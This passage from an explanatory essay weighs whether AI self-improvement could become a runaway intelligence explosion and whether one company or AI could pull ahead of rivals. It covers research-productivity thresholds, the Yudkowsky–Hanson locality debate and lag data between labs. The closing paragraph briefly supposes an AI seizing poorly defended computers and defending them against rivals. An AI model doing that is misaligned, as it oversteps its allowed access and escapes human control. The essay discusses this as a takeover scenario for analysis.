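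2. **From algorithms to capability.** On Epoch's index, doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to c = 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds as much.
3. **The threshold.** With these values, x must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional index point must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.
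4. **The actual response.** Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. If Anthropic's staff are now 4 times as productive, as they claimed in the survey, each point has added about 9 percent.

Nine percent per point is below the 15 percent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain it is based on is very likely an overestimate. Staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

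That is the figure the staff reported in October, but for a newer model. If that model scores 25 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, a twelvefold gain is about 10 percent per point. An average over almost two years could also hide a recent rise, and the threshold applies to the latest step. The reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, which would meet the threshold if fewer than about 4.5 points separated the two, assuming the polls are at all reliable.

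The result is sensitive to every input. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the loop would already have passed. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for frontier-scale training, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers.

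A second way to estimate x needs no surveys. Suppose one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher, a range that Cunningham and colleagues take from research published in 2023. If the company divides its budget sensibly, x is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running those copies. At 30 percent, the loop would sustain itself once that share reached about half, while at 15 percent, even spending the whole research budget on copies would not quite be enough. The share was probably still low in mid-2026, though at OpenAI it was rising fast.

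Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop did not yet sustain itself but was getting stronger. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. They also warn that an acceleration could stay narrow, in that AI might get rapidly better at finding algorithms that raise benchmark scores while abilities such as research taste or learning in unfamiliar surroundings improve no faster than before. Scores on well-defined tasks, like the one METR measured, could start rising twice as fast whether the acceleration was broad or narrow.

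### Naam's larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model but finds a much wider gap. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, meaning that each gain in capability would have to add 5 to 10 times as much to the next one as it does now.

The figures in Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation imply a much smaller gap, since 15 percent is less than twice 9 percent. But they applied the whole fourfold gain to research, even though they note that labour is only one part of research. A researcher who writes programs four times as fast still waits just as long for experiments. The next table uses the same model to show how many times stronger the loop would have to be if labour contributed only part of research effort.

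| Gain in staff productivity over 16 index points | Labour is all of research effort | Labour is half | Labour is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 3.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

Salaries are roughly a third of the cost of developing models, and a twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers. With these less generous assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues' model gives a gap of about Naam's size. They used more generous assumptions and still found the loop too weak, so their smaller gap is close to a best case for the loop, given their other inputs.

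Neither gap has to last. As companies hand more of the research to AI, labour's share of the total and the response to each index point could both grow. Naam doubts that this would be enough, because he sees diminishing returns at every step of AI research, which even fully autonomous AI researchers would face. In his October sequel, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he examines experiments in which many agents work in parallel. Larger groups got through a list of problems faster but could solve only slightly harder ones, and the gains shrank quickly. If research depends on rare breakthroughs, a company could run a million copies of today's models without getting many more breakthroughs. He admits that the data are sparse and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

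Naam also argued in September that progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration. METR later measured a faster pace in models the public had not seen, which weakens that point. It doesn't refute his main claim, since progress can double for a while in a loop that is too weak to sustain itself. Lambert (2026) had taken a similar position in March in *Lossy self-improvement*, expecting AI coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff.

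### What Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors expect

Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an explosion more seriously. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which need not amount to foom.

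One argument is that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such a company now employs thousands of people. If software then kept getting more efficient at its present rate, the AI workforce would grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

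Chan and colleagues then consider what could stop the loop:

- **Diminishing returns.** They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed there after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.
- **Compute.** They call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.
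- **Data.** They expect AI research to suffer less than fields such as biology, because an agent can quickly test a change to an AI system and see whether it helps.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In an economic model of both software and hardware, fast enough automation could overcome these tasks, but nobody has data on which tasks they will be.
- **Slow processes.** To avoid waiting for long training runs, developers could keep improving one model after its initial training instead of starting again, but it isn't clear how far that would get them.

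They call the result a "coherent pathway" that fits the existing evidence, not a forecast. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They also say that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The case for an explosion is weakest where it depends on r, because that evidence rests on limited data and simplified models, as they admit. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are among the authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work.

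If an explosion happened, Chan and colleagues think it could bring medical cures and new technologies years or decades earlier. It could also leave society too little time to prepare for dangerous capabilities, weaken human control over AI, and give whoever controlled the most advanced systems power that existing institutions could not check. They acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it did so in general, and that experiments and supply chains might slow technology even then. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lacks this information.

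In an August 2025 study by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that *effective compute*, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026 is already a threefold acceleration, though that range covers only one company and well-defined tasks.

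## Whether one system could pull ahead of the rest

METR's finding of a doubled pace concerns one company. Foom also requires a single AI or project to leave all its rivals behind, which is difficult if they soon learn whatever it has learned. Near the end of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson called this requirement, known as locality, "the real sticking point".

### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

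Yudkowsky's first reason to expect a local rise was that AIs with different designs can't easily exchange knowledge. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept. Their thoughts are then in effect in different languages, even if both AIs run the same code. They could start a common language by matching their concepts of the apple, but this takes work and is much harder when their architectures differ. In 2008, someone writing a chess program could get a database of games but not what another program had learned from them. It was easier to learn everything again from the raw examples, and cheaper computing would make it easier still.

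His second reason was that the same barrier applies to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI with different code. An AI that makes most of its own improvements would keep them to itself, along with any further improvements they lead to. Yudkowsky accepted that AIs able to do AI research could sell one another general insights, but he thought AIs that sophisticated would probably appear only after a takeoff had begun.

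He also doubted that specialised AIs would have to depend on one another. He thought an AI that could do biology research would be able to learn many other jobs, because human skills share many underlying mechanisms. He compared a mind with only one such skill to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

Language models have made trade in knowledge much easier than he expected. It is still hard to move knowledge directly between the weights of two differently built networks, but one network can write explanations or worked examples, in English or code, that the other learns from. Improvements to scaffolds can spread too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold, written by an agent running on an Anthropic model, also improved the performance of an OpenAI model.

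### Standards, leaks and suppliers

Hanson replied that the variety of designs Yudkowsky saw was typical of a young technology. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes also had supporters before people settled on what worked best. He argued that academics and visionaries have little reason to make their systems compatible, but that companies selling software do have a reason. Once many developers share a standard, they can share improvements, and a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats them. AI has since moved some way towards a shared standard, with the transformer as the common basis of today's language models.

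Earlier in the debate, Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, whether the product is a lawnmower or an AI. Three of them matter most here:

- **Lumpy design.** If quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, the best product can be much better than the rest.
- **Information leaks.** The more competitors learn about one another's work, the more they copy the leader, which narrows its lead.
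- **Interdependence.** If companies need inputs from one another, the winner's gains are also its suppliers' gains.

Hanson argued that the gains from farming and industry were shared much more evenly than those from the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors and added *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement.

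Hanson imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each of which would double a system's effectiveness and so help its owner find the next. Together they would improve the system about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough for foom, and he saw no sign of such a series in AI research. To extend his example, suppose five equally good companies are looking for these insights. If each insight leaks to all five before anyone finds the next, the chance that one company finds all twenty is about 1 in 19 trillion. If the finder instead keeps each insight secret, and each one doubles its speed at finding later ones, the chance rises to about 7 percent. A company that found the first three would have a 42 percent chance of finding the other seventeen.

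Even if Hanson is right about leaks, progress could still be fast, and he agreed that an AI industry with shared standards might grow very quickly as a whole. Yudkowsky answered that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that people will keep up with AIs, since nobody can install an AI's improvements in a human brain.

### Algorithms, data and chips spread differently

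The insight behind a better algorithm may be short enough to explain in one conversation, which makes it easy to leak. It may also be easy to hide, because only a few people need to know it. Sometimes rivals can reproduce an advance once they know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Several other laboratories built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

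The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with new research and others work out what it did and catch up. In the firm's examples, however, the leader has already released a model that rivals can study. A company that used a new algorithm only for its own research would give rivals far less to study.

Leaks can also help leading companies, which read published research, study open models and hire from universities and smaller laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, so a researcher with a good idea has a reason to take it to a leading company.

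Rivals can buy data from the same suppliers or copy it from a leading model through distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models.

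Those smaller models came closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 62 percent on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 and 34 percent on the same tests. Distillation also does not easily replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

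Some followers would need roughly a tenfold saving in compute to keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Chips can't leak, so a follower has to pay for them and find a willing seller. Export controls make this harder for Chinese companies, though they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Most of the large innovations of recent years, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute, partly because testing new ideas is expensive.

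The interdependence Hanson describes limits the leader's advantage, because a chipmaker that profits from the leader's success can expand its factories and also sell to the leader's rivals. But this helps the rivals only if they can pay, and a leader with higher revenue can outbid them. Unlike a chip, a scaffold is software, so it can leak as easily as an algorithm.

### How far behind the followers are

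Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so these models show how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first had them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. This increase is too small to show that the leaders are pulling away.

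*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

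The lag also depends on the skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These differences can make a lead appear to vanish. In May 2026 Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the benchmarks measured other abilities, and Barry's later figure for cybersecurity is still within Amodei's range.

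The leading companies are close to one another too. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI for 23 days in November and December 2025 and for 14 days in February and March 2026. Some of these changes may be noise, since Google's lead in February was under one point and the uncertainty range for its score was about ten points wide. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with 169 points and Google's best model scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That three-point difference was less than half the average gap between open and closed models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index.

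So far, Hanson's prediction has held up better. Large insights have given companies leads of weeks or months, and rivals have caught up despite using different models and, in some cases, far less compute. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only models the public can use or download. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and METR measured a faster pace at Anthropic partly because it included unreleased ones. A foom would probably start inside a company and not show up in public rankings at first. Companies can also withhold their strongest systems, as OpenAI did when it restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. If they did this with their best general models, rivals could no longer distil them and outsiders could no longer measure the lag.

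### What a three-month lead could become

Short leads today also don't show what would happen if AI did all the research and r, the returns to research, were above 1. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more of the best AIs on their own research than their rivals can. In April 2026 it considered the benefit "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected that to change within a few years. The gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

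Suppose two companies have identical AIs and equal, fixed stocks of chips, but the second starts its self-improvement loop three months after the first. Neither learns from the other. The table gives the first company's software efficiency as a multiple of the second's, using the earlier research model with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one month.

| Months since the first company started | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
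|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 60 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 1,150 | 8 | 2.8 |

A steady lag in months doesn't show whether the leader's advantage is shrinking or growing rapidly. The second company is exactly three months behind in every row and column of the table. If r is below 1, that lag matters less and less over time. If r is 1.2, the leader's software eventually becomes more than a thousand times as efficient as the second company's.

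Leaks might not prevent this. The table would look the same if the second company did no research and copied everything the first did with a three-month delay. The gap will widen unless copying speeds up along with progress. AI could help rivals work out the leader's methods faster, but they would still have to train a new model. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months even if they understood every innovation immediately.

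A larger stock of chips could matter more than an early start. If r were 1.2 and the second company had twice as many chips as the first, its software would overtake the first company's about nine months after the first company started. A small project with a brilliant algorithm could lose its lead to a richer rival that found or copied the same algorithm a few months later.

Even a huge lead could be temporary. If both companies with equal chips hit a limit at a millionfold improvement, the first would get there after about 11 months, when its software would be around 360 times as efficient as the second's. The second would catch up three months later. To keep its lead, the first company would have to use those months to gain something its rival couldn't also have. One example is the poorly defended computers that Yudkowsky imagined an AI taking over. If the AI then defended them against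 its rivals, no other company could use them, whereas any number of companies can use the same algorithm.
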